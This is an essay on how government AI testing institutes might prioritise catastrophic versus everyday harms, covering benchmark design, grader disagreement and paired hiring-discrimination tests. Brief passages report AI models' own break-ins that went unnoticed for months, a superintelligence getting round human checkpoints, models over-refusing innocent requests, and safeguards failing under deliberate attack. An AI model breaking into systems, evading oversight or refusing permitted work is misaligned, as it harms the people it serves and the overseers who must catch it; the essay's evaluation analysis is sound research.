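Government testing is a way to gather evidence. Casper and colleagues list institutes that evaluate AI systems as the first of their 15 recommended measures, and they acknowledge that Bommasani and colleagues also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. Someone who opposes a ban on powerful models because the harm is unproven could therefore still support testing them for weapons knowledge. The demand for strong evidence is a better argument against premature laws than against tests of unproven harms. But it does not show which tests should come first, because a government could also collect better evidence about biased hiring.

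### Time to act on the result

Testing for immediate harms also allows a government to learn from its mistakes. Suppose a tester finds that a model ranks CVs with men's names higher. The developer retrains the model, the tester repeats the test, and both can see whether the gap has closed. Complaints from applicants may later show whether the fix worked outside the laboratory. But nobody may ever find out whether a tester's warning about biological weapons was right, because people would expect no attack in most years anyway.

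But some harms leave little time to act after the first case. An engineered virus could infect people in several countries before doctors recognised it. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. A clean record is poor evidence of safety for harms of this type. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

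Sceptics answer that a catastrophe would have to pass through several stages, and people could intervene at each one. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "checkpoints" argument. A superintelligent AI would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until somebody built a fully automated economy. Governments could refuse to give it access to weapons. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and switch the computers off, although he has since become more worried.

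Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing, because a system much more capable than people at planning and persuasion could get round them. They think the earlier checkpoints are more promising, though they note that experts disagree about what these are. This supports government testing, since a checkpoint is useless if nobody notices when it is reached, and Anthropic overlooked its own models' break-ins for about three months.

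In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor offered a different reason to expect more time. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in people and organisations will limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

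If they are right, governments will often have time to respond to a first case. The argument is stronger for changes that need many organisations to cooperate, such as automating medicine, than for an attack by one person, who does not have to wait for a regulator or procurement department.

Kapoor and colleagues want many defences against AI risks and do not conclude that governments should concentrate on present harms. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from damage, the most neglected defence. The three researchers are known for doubting predictions of superintelligence, but they are building tests for one of the most speculative risks, that AI begins to improve itself. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, so as to get early warning. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, which limits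 what any test can achieve. If one model fails a test for weapons knowledge and its developer withdraws it, an attacker may be able to use another.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion in September 2026, as seems to happen at least once a year. But one of the triggers was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had really happened, so not all of that attention went to purely hypothetical harms.

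Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned one group to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, other groups to read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group to read no headlines. Everyone then rated different outcomes on measures such as how likely they were and how much they would matter.

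The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines became slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference at the edge of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. This one mixed result is weak evidence of distraction, and overall the experiments count against the idea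 that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about others.

However, these studies measure what individuals think just after reading a few headlines, not how a minister sets a budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

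Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign of distraction in politics. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in the same period that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, but anyone can check the laws. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, even suggest that warning of extinction is a poor way to win attention. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

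The conflict is harder to avoid inside a testing institute, because an institute with money for only one more post can't hire both a microbiologist and a specialist in discrimination. The House of Lords committee thought that the British government had already "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", though no experiment has tested that judgement. The distraction argument may therefore be right about particular budgets, even though it is weak as a claim about public opinion.

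### Whose interests each side serves

Some critics go further and say that warnings about all-powerful AI benefit the companies that issue them. The Nature editors argued that such warnings encourage investment, weaken the case for regulation and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has questioned the credibility of people who promote AI's potential and then warn of its dangers.

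Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first part of this. Investment in generative AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also point out that industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that tells politicians its technology might kill everyone risks stricter regulation.

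Demands for proof can also serve companies' interests. Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and fossil fuels, and the wording is often similar. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should not create new rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford research centre, applied the same reasoning to an immediate harm when he said there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Casper and colleagues also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the company ties of 5 of its 17 authors. The paper was later updated with a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

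A narrow definition of safety can also let developers pass a test easily while their models cause other harms. A chatbot that reliably refuses to write slurs may still sort job applicants unfairly or help somebody break into a hospital's computers. Testing only for the risk of human extinction could likewise miss a product that defames people every day.

The House of Lords committee accepted that some organisations may gain by exaggerating risk and others by playing it down. Because both kinds of interest exist, a government can't tell which harms matter most by looking at who stands to gain, but these interests are a good reason not to let developers choose the tests.

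### Testing what others cannot

Another view is that a government institute should test what nobody else can, and leave the rest to regulators, companies and universities. Weapons knowledge is the clearest case, because judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work may require classified information that university labs lack and companies should not hold.

Other public bodies already deal with many immediate harms. In January 2024 the British government told the House of Lords committee about its existing work on cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. This included an election security team, a counter-terrorism strategy and measures under the Online Safety Act, a law on harmful internet content. A new institute that repeated this work might add little.

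This argument depends on other bodies doing their share. The same committee found that the government was relying on regulators but was too slow to give them the staff and powers they needed. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found that neither Britain nor the United States required developers to assess the risks of their models, or to have outsiders do so. If a government leaves discrimination to a regulator that has no access to the models, it has in effect decided that nobody will test for it.

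The distinction between the two kinds of work is also not clear-cut. For a national security study, *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 50 experts and concluded that generative AI mostly amplifies existing problems such as fraud and disinformation. They advised the new AI Safety Institute to study how people and organisations use models, not just what individual models can do. That work depends more on social scientists than on access to secret information.

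Testing for some immediate harms also requires special authority. In many countries, an ordinary researcher cannot lawfully generate sexual images of children to find out whether a model will make them. The division of labour therefore supports testing for weapons knowledge, but not putting every speculative harm before every immediate one. Testing for loss of control, for instance, depends more on skill and access to models than on classified information, and a well-funded independent group could do much of it.

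### Everyday harms that add up

All of these arguments treat everyday harms and catastrophes as competing for the same money. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that everyday harms can turn into catastrophes. She calls the familiar picture, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, "decisive" risk. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until one further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

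Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, in which several problems together destroy civilisation, though none would have been enough alone. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Criminals control huge numbers of insecure household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another fail to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

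Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that governments should look for thresholds and early signs of instability. This second answer is only partly convincing, because she does not identify the thresholds and accepts that researchers still have to build and check the models for finding them. The scenario describes a possible route to disaster but gives little indication of how likely it is.

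Kasirzadeh's argument suggests that people who study bias and people who study extinction have something to discuss, but it gives only limited support to testing for toxic content first. The final shock in her scenario is a cyberattack, and AI-assisted biological weapons are among the earlier problems. She also says that not every social risk could contribute to a catastrophe. Because the damage builds up across many models and institutions, a test of one model would not reveal it. She recommends a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

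### A worked example

Some of these arguments fit into a simple sum. For tests that cost the same:

**Value of a test = expected yearly harm × chance that the result changes a decision × share of the harm then averted**

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a government can afford one more test, and toxic content causes 100 units of harm a year. A test for toxic content has a 10% chance of changing a decision, such as whether a developer must improve its filters, and that change would avert 20% of the harm. The test would therefore avert an expected 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 units of harm a year.

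The alternative is to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. An attack would cause 1,000,000 units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is 1,000 units a year. The test result has a higher chance of changing a decision, 30%, but the change would avert only 10% of the harm.

| Test | Expected yearly harm | Chance of changing a decision | Share averted | Value |
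|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Biological attack, 0.1% a year | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Biological attack, 0.001% a year | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The biological test is worth 15 times as much as the toxicity test at the higher probability, but less than a sixth as much at the lower one. The two are worth the same when the yearly chance of an attack is 2 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.1), or 1 in 15,000. Two officials who agree about everything else could choose different tests because one thinks the chance is 1 in 5,000 and the other 1 in 50,000. The evidence available to them is unlikely to settle a difference of that size.

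The result also depends on which tests others already run. Suppose companies test thoroughly for toxic content, so a government test has only a 1% chance of changing a decision. Its value then drops from 2 to 0.2, and the biological test is worth more even at the lower probability. A government may know more about which tests others are running than about the chance of an attack.

The formula takes a single probability, and here nobody has a reliable one. A programme could average the estimates. If it gave the 0.1% figure a 6% chance of being right and the 0.001% figure a 94% chance, the biological test would be worth about 2.1, slightly more than the toxicity test. Averaging gives great influence to the most alarming estimate that anybody takes seriously. Price would probably accept that, since he thinks decisions about risk have to use rough expert judgements when nothing better exists.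 Somebody who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of such estimates would say the average is no more meaningful than the guesses that went into it. The difficulty is worst for extinction, because no one can agree on the size of the harm and a large enough figure would rank the extinction test above every other.

The sum also ignores fairness, because it counts a unit of harm the same whoever suffers it. Toxic and discriminatory outputs tend to hurt the same groups repeatedly, while a pandemic would threaten almost everyone. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether existential risk should rank first when wealthy countries do most of the ranking and people elsewhere already suffer from misinformation, as in Kenya. Casper and colleagues add that Western researchers focus on race and gender and may overlook caste, religion and the 22 official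 languages of India. A government could give extra weight to harms to people who already have less protection, but it would have to defend that weight.

The formula also assumes that a test can only help. If a poor test wrongly clears a dangerous model, a minister may become less cautious as a result, and the test then has negative value. This matters most for weapons and loss of control, where the proxies are weakest. The formula also compares one additional test with another, so its results change as the programme grows. A first biological test might be worth more than a first toxicity test, but a tenth biological test might be worth less than either because it repeats most of what the other nine found.

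## Tests of what models say: toxic content, illegal advice and false statements

Most tests for toxic content, illegal advice and misinformation involve asking a model questions and grading its answers. This can be quick. In 2025, one company tested 20 models in less than three weeks. Interpreting the scores is harder, because they depend heavily on how the testers wrote the questions and graded the answers.

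### How a content test works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write prompts that invite the model to break a rule, such as a request for a joke about an ethnic group.
2. Send the prompts to the model and save its replies.
3. Grade each reply as acceptable or unacceptable under the rule.
4. Report the percentage of unacceptable replies, for each category and overall.

People can grade the replies, but a test may produce thousands, so testers often have another language model grade them and ask people to check a sample.

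The grading rule can change the result completely. Suppose a library's chatbot must not give away the endings of detective novels, and a tester asks it ten times who committed the murder in a particular book. The table shows how its replies would score under three rules.

| Reply | Number of replies | Rule 1: refuse to answer | Rule 2: name no suspect | Rule 3: don't name the murderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
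| Declines to answer | 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Discusses the plot but names nobody | 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Names the wrong character | 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names the murderer | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Failure rate** | | **70%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The chatbot behaves the same way in all three columns. Rule 3 probably fits the library's purpose best, since a wrong guess spoils nothing, but the grader must know how the book ends.

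Real tests can differ even more than this. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran five popular safety tests on 13 open models and graded every answer by all five tests' methods. All five tests had categories based on AI companies' usage policies. For one test's prompts, that test's own grader marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while the strictest of the other four marked 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first grader counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the other checked for specific harmful details.

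Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that unsafe rates varied more when they changed the grading method than when they changed the prompts. The typical standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across grading methods and 9.9 across prompts. The result held for 8 of the 13 models, and they call it suggestive because their sample was small.

A grading model can also make mistakes. MLCommons, the association behind the AILuminate test, uses several grading models together, partly because a single model might be biased towards its developer's other products. It keeps their identities secret so that nobody can build a chatbot to suit them. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the graders are set to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. The researchers consider grading errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in the scores.

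### Refusing innocent requests

If the library's chatbot refused every question, it would have a failure rate of 0% under all three rules, even though it would be useless for ordinary questions such as when the library opens.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models, which anyone can download and modify, for *The Safety Divide*. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each, and combined three measures into a "guardrail score": how often the model refused, how often it gave harmful information under a disclaimer, and how often its reply contained harmful content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 out of 100, largely because it refused nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of its results. The other models scored from 57 (Google's Gemma-3) to 84 (Microsoft's Phi-4).

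The models produced harmful content in 68% of replies to a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers, and in 14% of replies to a request for Holocaust denial material. When researchers asked for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, 44% of replies were harmful, although many of the addresses were wrong. The test used ten prompts, which is enough to show that open models can write such things but too few to estimate how often they do.

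ADL also tested two of OpenAI's closed models for comparison. GPT-5 scored 75, while the older GPT-4o scored 94. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give partial or general answers to some sensitive questions instead of refusing, and ADL accepts that GPT-5's replies were not necessarily worse. This is hard to settle because the grading relied on searching for words such as "kill", "bomb" and "racist". A reply that explained why a conspiracy theory was racist could have counted against the model, though people also reviewed some of the results.

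Testers can avoid rewarding blanket refusal by measuring how often a model turns down innocent requests. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tests, describes 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. A model should answer a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for instance. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* describes a similar test of 26 models, with one set of sensitive but innocent prompts and another of toxic ones. To do well, a model must answer the first set and refuse the second.

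Tests of excessive refusal also give different results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the same model refused between 13% and 58% of requests, depending on the test. A government that publishes a safety score should therefore also publish a refusal rate for innocent requests, and say which prompts it used for both.

### Scores by category

AILuminate gives each chatbot a grade by comparing it with a reference system, which MLCommons bases on the two best-scoring small open models. The calculation is a simple ratio:

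**Ratio = chatbot's percentage of unsafe replies ÷ reference system's percentage of unsafe replies**

A ratio of up to 0.5 is rated "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair". Anything higher is "Poor". If 2% of the reference system's replies were unsafe, a chatbot with 2.4% would have a ratio of 1.2 and be rated "Good", and one with 4% would have a ratio of 2 and be rated "Fair". "Excellent" instead requires that no more than 0.1% of all the chatbot's replies be unsafe.

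MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced. None was graded "Excellent", four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Mistral Large was "Fair" by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output. A grade for a model alone may therefore be a poor guide to a product with protections added or removed.

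The relative scale is convenient for buyers but awkward for governments, because "Good" means about as safe as the best small open models, which may not be safe enough. A chatbot's grade could also fall because the reference system improved, even if the chatbot's behaviour had not changed.

AIR-Bench 2024, the test based on the 314 risks in AIR 2024, scores models on an absolute scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores from an October 2025 release for models from eight companies.

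| Model | Average | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
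| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Seven of the eight models did worst on system and operational risks, which include unlicensed legal and medical advice. GPT-5 did worst on content safety, which covers subjects such as violence and hate. All eight companies have since had more than a year to improve their models, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

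*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covers more models and splits the results into ten narrower categories. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool used in the study. The tool generated 25 prompts from each of ten written policies and graded the models' replies. Contreras removed 24 prompts whose replies the tool had graded inconsistently. A person then checked 226 replies and agreed with 93% of the grades.

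The average share of safe replies ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. The share varied much more between categories than between models.

| Category | Average safe replies | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use, such as scams | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
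| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

The ranking of individual models deserves little weight. Most categories had only 22 to 25 prompts, so a single reply could move a model's score by four points or more. No two models differed significantly after Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons.

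The lowest scores in the table partly reflect strict rules. The privacy policy forbade any text falsely attributed to a real person without that person's consent. A model would fail for writing a parody of a president's speech, even one that nobody could mistake for a real speech. Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard imitations of public figures as satire and deliberately allow them. The score for professional advice depended largely on whether the model included a disclaimer. AIR-Bench and Contreras both found professional advice to be a weak area, but neither result shows that the advice was bad.

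### False statements

The 95.7% score for misinformation is useful evidence that models reject famous myths, but it does not show whether they get ordinary facts right. Contreras gives examples of prompts that ask whether 5G spreads COVID-19, whether vaccines cause autism and whether NASA staged the moon landing. Models' training data includes many rebuttals of these claims.

Journalists have tested that more directly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The main figures, reproduced in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, are much worse than those from the myth test. The broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong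 in 31%, and 20% had major factual errors, including invented details and outdated information.

Sourcing problems should be separated from false statements. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the figure for any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. An answer can be true and still cite the wrong article, which matters to the publisher and to a reader who wants to check it, but is less harmful than an invented arrest. The 20% figure is therefore more relevant to misinformation.

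The EBU and BBC reported some improvement since an earlier BBC study, although the two studies are not directly comparable. Their companion guide for developers counts refusing to answer a legitimate news question as a failure, so an assistant could not do well just by refusing.

Results from automated tests of factual accuracy vary widely by task. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the 15 best models on one test added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of their document summaries. On AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions in six fields including law and health, 26 models had "hallucination rates" between 22% and 94%.

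That second range is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answered correctly. For the remaining questions, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 36 wrong and declines four. Its hallucination rate is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%, although only 36% of its replies were false. The rate measures overconfidence, which matters in a medical chatbot because a patient cannot easily tell a confident guess from a reliable answer.

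Models also have trouble when users hold false beliefs. Stanford HAI describes KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about the difference between knowing something and believing it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% for true beliefs but 64.4% for false beliefs stated in the first person. Newer models averaged 95% when the false belief was someone else's and 62.6% when it was the user's own. Patients often describe their illness this way, by saying what they think is wrong. An audit of health advice would need realistic questions of that kind and doctors to grade the answers, since a myth test or a check for disclaimers could miss a dangerous mistake.

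### Languages other than English

Most of the results above are for English, and a model that behaves well in one language may not do so in another. Translating English prompts is the cheapest way to check this, but a translated insult may mean little in the new language, and the test omits the insults that speakers of that language use.

For Hindi, MLCommons's suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture. MLCommons therefore had Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, work with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 new prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Ghosh and colleagues also found that many African languages lack grading models good enough for the test, so a government could collect replies in one of these languages and still have no automatic way to grade them. MLCommons has published AILuminate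 results in English and French, and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions.

Language affects ability as well as safety. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Weaker ability in a language can distort safety scores in either direction. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems looked safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A model with poor Swahili might score well on safety for the same reason, then score worse when its Swahili improved.

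In the EBU study, assistants routinely misrepresented the news in all 14 languages covered, not only the smaller ones. National institutes are well placed to test languages jointly, because each can supply native speakers who know the local slurs, scams and laws. They would need to agree on the grading rule first, or they could mistake a difference between graders for a difference between languages.

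### Whether the tests measure what they claim

Researchers check safety tests by comparing how they rank models. Two good tests of hate speech should rank models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles a ranking from a test for fraud. If the two hate speech rankings differ widely, at least one of the tests is probably poor.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that this second condition held in only four of ten categories. The tests ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. People disagree about where a rude joke or a harsh political opinion becomes hateful, and each test defines hate speech differently. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places whatever the method, but those in the middle moved a good deal, and one model built for finance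 moved nine places out of 13.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) checked 56 tests on 53 models and also found that safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked models differently. They say a test may be faulty, or two sound tests may measure different parts of a broad idea such as bias.

BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, seems to be mislabelled as a test of bias. Companies often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias, but Desai and colleagues found that this score ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. A higher score may simply mean a more capable model, as with the benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study.

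Many tests also lack basic statistics. For *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 published tests and found weaknesses in their subjects, tasks and scoring that undermined the claims people based on them. Only 16% of these tests used estimates of uncertainty or statistical comparisons, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation. Without such statistics, a minister cannot tell whether a model that scores 91% is safer than one that scores 89%.

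### Near-perfect scores

Models now do very well on plain requests for obviously harmful text. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a collection of five tests covering subjects such as self-harm, harassment and social bias. Stanford AIMS lists three of the five (XSTest, HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team) as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate good models from better ones. In Contreras's results, scores were closest to the maximum for famous myths, scams and hate speech, and far below it for professional advice, privacy and sexual content. The assistants' answers about the news also scored far below the maximum.

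A high score is progress because it means that an ordinary person who bluntly asks for a racist pamphlet will usually not get one. But determined users can still get past the protections. Stanford HAI reports that safety scores fell for nearly every system when MLCommons tested it under deliberate attack. A small failure rate also matters at scale, since a model that mishandled 2% of a million harmful requests would produce 20,000 harmful replies.

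The HELM Safety scores may also be bunched near the top because of the test more than the models. AIR-Bench scores from the same period ranged from 0.40 to 0.93, so a government that looked only at HELM Safety would have seen much smaller differences between companies than one that used AIR-Bench. When nearly every model passes a test, it is still an easy way to notice if a new version has become worse, but repeating it on every new model to look for new dangers is a poor use of a specialist's time.

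### From scores to harm

None of these studies tracked whether users of low-scoring models came to more harm. A link is plausible for some categories. For example, a chatbot that readily writes scam messages is more useful to a fraudster than one that refuses. But content tests don't measure how many fraudsters use the chatbot or what else they could have used, and the amount of harm depends on both.

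Scores also go out of date quickly. Contreras finished testing Grok 3 in early June 2025. A month later, the Grok chatbot on X produced antisemitic text and praised Hitler after an update relaxed its safety filters. Any earlier score would have described a different system, so testers would have had to repeat the test after the update to catch the change.

Other harms develop over a long conversation, so single-question tests cannot detect them. Stanford HAI describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, an AI companion app. They found harms such as verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm, and some users went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or depend on the chatbot. Testing for this would mean simulating weeks of conversation or studying real conversations with users' consent. Both are slower and more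 expensive than sending a thousand prompts, but a government would learn more from them about the people it is trying to protect.

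## Paired tests for discriminatory decisions

A model that politely rejects a woman's job application would pass most tests for harmful text. To find out whether her sex affected the decision, a tester has to see what the model does with the same application from a man.

### How a paired test works

Economists developed the method to study human employers. They sent out fictitious CVs under names common among White or Black Americans and counted the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites two well-known examples. In a 2004 study, applications with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. In a 2022 study of about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the gap in callback rates was 1.6 percentage points.

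The same method works on a model:

1. Write an application with a detail that indicates race, sex, age or another protected trait, such as the applicant's name.
2. Make a copy that differs only in that detail.
3. Give the model each version separately and ask for a decision, such as whether to offer an interview.
4. Repeat with many applications, jobs and names.
5. Compare the decisions for the two groups.

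Suppose a model assesses 100 pairs and recommends interviewing 60 of the men and 45 of the women. US employers often compare such rates by dividing the lower one by the higher one:

**Selection-rate ratio = 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75**

The four-fifths guideline, a long-standing rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this model would need a closer look.

The individual pairs contain more information than the totals. They might look like this:

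| | Woman recommended | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Man recommended** | 40 | 20 |
| **Man rejected** | 5 | 35 |

The model made the same decision for both applicants in 75 pairs. In the other 25, the decision changed with the name, and the man did better in 20. If sex made no difference, those 25 pairs should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

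An employer's real applicants differ in experience and skill, so a ratio of 0.75 among them is only a reason to investigate. In a paired test the applications differ in only one detail, so any consistent gap must come from that detail, even if the ratio is well above 0.8.

### Small gaps and millions of applications

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned qualifications at random instead of making identical pairs. With so many CVs this works about as well, because each gender and racial group ends up with similar qualifications on average.

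Black men scored 0.3 points lower than comparable White men, and even this small gap could affect who gets hired. If an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would succeed. Compared with White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired, White women 1.4 percentage points more likely, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely.

If 35% of White men succeeded, 33.6% of Black men would. The ratio would be 0.96, well above the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.8. Yet out of every million applications from Black men, 14,000 fewer would succeed than if they had the same success rate as White men.

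Hiring software operates on this scale. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 356 million applications were submitted in 2024 through Workday, which sells such software. The figure comes from people suing the company, who cited one of its witnesses, and it includes applications that no AI tool assessed. Popular software can also repeat the same mistake at many companies. Applying elsewhere can help someone rejected by a prejudiced manager, but it may not help someone rejected by a model if the next employer uses the same one.

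### What the main studies found

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used 70 decisions, including job offers, loans, parole and organ transplants, and varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. Claude was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely for people over 60. The effect of race was much smaller when the prompt indicated race only through a name. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced the differences.

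Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found racial bias in the other direction. They studied three models that turn text into numbers and calculate how closely a CV matches a job description. After adding 120 names to more than 500 real CVs, they found that the models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of comparisons and women's names in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a gap appeared, not its size. They also found that the models could favour Black names in most cases if names were matched by how common they are in a different way.

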